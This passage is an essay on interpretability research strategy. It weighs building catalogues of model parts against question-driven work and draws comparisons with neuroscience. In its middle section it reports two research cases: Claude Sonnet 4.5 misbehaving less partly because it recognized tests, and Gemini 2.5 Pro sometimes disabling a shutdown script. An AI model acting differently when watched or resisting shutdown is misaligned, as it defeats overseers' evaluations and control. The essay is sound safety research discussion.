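The third premise is the weakest. Neuroscientists catalogued cell types without agreeing on what a cell type is, and comparing two imperfect atlases helped show which clusters to trust. Sharkey and colleagues concede that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that close study of small models might reveal recurring motifs, which researchers could use to make their methods more efficient. Some cataloguing may therefore be necessary to find better units.

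### Questions before catalogues

The same difficulties can lead to different advice. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, starts from similar problems with neurons and dictionary features. It says they may require a new basis for describing activations, or may instead be a reason to query and edit models in ordinary language. Someone who prefers to start from questions could argue as follows:

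1. A catalogue repays its cost only if researchers look things up in it often enough.
2. Without stable units, most entries about one model won't apply to the next.
3. To answer a particular question, researchers need only a decomposition that works for that question.
4. So they should choose the question first and build only the tools it requires.

The closest published position is in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts with a goal relevant to AI safety, picks a "proxy task" (a test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal), and tries the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes the same change as a move toward work that researchers can validate on current models.

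The team doesn't argue from missing landmarks, so the first two premises are again a reconstruction. Its stated reasons include disappointing progress, the persistent errors of dictionaries and the way models compensate for disabled parts. But the team does remark that most of what researchers learn about a model far from future systems isn't directly useful. Studying such a model mainly provides evidence about which methods work.

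That remark is also a reason to work on methods, so the two arguments are more similar than they seem. Both oppose large catalogues of unreliable parts. They differ mainly on whether to judge a new method by the quality of the parts it finds or by how it performs against simple alternatives on a task.

Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the team's main example. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, only one of which suggested a test, to find a direction for "this is a test". Subtracting this direction from the activations raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers only partly understood the model, and dictionary features worked no better than the direction from the single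 pair of prompts.

In another case, the DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to identify any parts inside the model. *Automated interp Research Agenda* warns that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what happens inside a model, but here the researchers tested their guess by changing the prompt.

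Researchers can still use general tools to find things they hadn't thought to look for. The DeepMind team regrets judging SAEs in 2024 mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. It had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. However, while using SAEs to study hallucinations, researchers it supervised unexpectedly found features that seem to indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. The team now recommends SAEs for open-ended discovery, and a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

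Researchers can start from a question without first choosing a measurable task. Lindsey's group may begin with a question as vague as "What is the Assistant?" and explore until it finds an answer. Lindsey uses objective tasks mostly as a final check.

### When does a catalogue pay?

How strong the case for starting with questions is depends on how often people consult a catalogue and how much of it survives retraining. Suppose a catalogue takes $C$ hours to make and saves $s$ hours on each later question. It pays for itself after $C/s$ questions. If a share $r$ of its entries carries over to the next model, and finding out which ones takes $m$ hours, the next catalogue costs

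$$(1-r)\,C+m$$

With invented figures of $C=1{,}000$ and $s=10$, the first catalogue must help with 100 questions to save as much time as it took to build. If three quarters of the entries carry over and matching them takes 50 hours, the second catalogue takes 300 hours and must help with 30 questions. If a tenth carry over, it takes 950 hours and must help with 95. Even a catalogue that never carries over can be worthwhile if enough people study the same model, as they did with InceptionV1.

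Some findings carry over without any matching of parts. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford post, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text with a different architecture from transformers. The designers of those models could use a description of the mechanism without needing the index number of any particular head, so the second premise is too strong if "entries" includes such descriptions.

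Critics also worry about what task-driven research leaves out. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that does so will survive, and this may not be the work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

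These objections support basic research, but not necessarily a search for universal units. A researcher can pursue a deep question, such as how a model plans ahead, without first cataloguing its features.

### Full access instead of landmarks

A third argument is that neuroscience offers little guidance either way:

1. Neuroscientists need landmarks largely because they can record from and control only a few cells at a time, and soon lose them.
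2. In a frozen network, researchers can record from and change every part as often as they like.
3. So they can do without many of the landmarks that neuroscientists need.
4. The success of atlases is therefore weak evidence that interpretability needs something similar, and the lack of landmarks is weak evidence that tool-building will fail.

The second premise comes from Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, which lists six advantages of interpretability over neuroscience and urges researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Olah doesn't draw the conclusion about the precedent, and he says he knows little about actual neuroscience. The table shows which purpose of a landmark each advantage could serve.

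| Advantage over neuroscience | Job of a landmark |
|---|---|
| Recording every neuron's response to any number of inputs | Address, since nobody has to find a cell before recording from it |
| Knowing the strength and sign of every connection | Prior knowledge, in part, since weights can suggest what a neuron does |
| Having fewer distinct neurons, because many share weights | None, though it makes starting over cheaper |
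| Designing inputs that excite a chosen neuron | None, since the researcher has already chosen the neuron |
| Switching off, setting or rewriting any part | Access |
| Studying exactly the same network as everyone else | Address, shared by all laboratories |

Designed inputs help researchers separate causes from coincidences. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a head, an ear or just fur. A program can start with an image of random noise and adjust it to excite the neuron more. If a complete head appears, with the eyes and ears in place, the neuron is probably detecting heads. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network that predicts a brain cell's responses, but some features of the resulting image may excite only the network and not the cell.

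Researchers can also do much more to a network than switch neurons off. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes work in which researchers removed trees from generated images and made a game-playing agent blind to one type of enemy without harming its other skills. Others rebuilt a large part of a network by hand and inserted their version into the original.

None of the six advantages gives researchers a way to match the parts of one network to those of another. The last makes matching unnecessary, but only while everyone studies the same weights. The third, weight sharing, mostly helps with image networks, where it can reduce the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more.

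Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists in 2026, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference. He told them that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. The account agrees, because researchers can freeze and reset a model and run far more experiments on it than on a mouse. But it considers the appeal poorly suited to its audience, many of whom want to understand animals in particular.

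At the same conference, Alex Williams of New York University taught a session on comparing neural signals. In his view, the best method depends on the data and the question. So even neuroscientists, who have landmarks, have to let the question guide their choice of tools.

### The same mechanism in two training runs

Two example tasks show where the arguments apply. In the first, a researcher has found the mechanism that continues repeated sequences in a model from one training run, and wants to find it in a model of the same architecture from another run. In the second, a colleague wants to explain a single output of one fixed model.

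| Job | Same mechanism in two runs | One output of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Needed, and available in each run | Needed and available |
| Correspondence | Needed, and mostly missing | Not needed |
| Access | Needed to test the match, and available | Needed and available |
| Prior knowledge | Shortens the search | Shortens the search |

The argument from full access is nearly right for the colleague. She can trace and change any part of the network, and her explanation doesn't depend on where another training run would have put the same neuron.

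The researcher with two training runs is worse off. In the small model that Wang and colleagues trained from four seeds, the induction heads have different index numbers in different runs, so using the numbers from one run to find the heads in another could mislead her. Full access lets her test all eight heads in the right layer, but if she picks the one that continues repeated sequences, she has matched the heads by function. Sharkey and colleagues call this general approach finding components for given roles, as opposed to finding roles for given components.

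She could instead write down a rule before looking at what the heads in the second run do with repeated text. For example, she could choose the layer-1 head whose weights read most strongly from a previous-token head, then test whether it continues repeated sequences. With seed 1 as the first run, the other three runs have one, one and two induction heads among the eight in that layer. A rule that picked heads at random would succeed in all three with a probability of only

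$$\frac18\times\frac18\times\frac28=\frac1{256}$$

If her rule worked in all three, she would have reason to treat it as a landmark, but she would still rely on function to find the previous-token head.

Starting from the question, she can ask how each model continues repeated sequences and compare the answers. But if she describes one model in terms of heads and the other in terms of dictionary features, she can't tell whether the mechanisms differ or only the descriptions. She also has to decide whether two heads in one model can count as the counterpart of one head in the other. Both problems are about units, so the case for better methods is strongest here. Yet she knows what to look for only because earlier researchers described induction heads before anyone had settled on the right units.

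The two tasks can also turn into each other. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 concerned one fixed model, so it didn't need a correspondence between models. An auditor of a later model would want to find the same mechanism, and could repeat the procedure with the same pair of prompts. But even in Sonnet 4.5, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, and some of them didn't bring out the hidden misbehavior, so the auditor would need to check more than whether the new model stops talking about tests.
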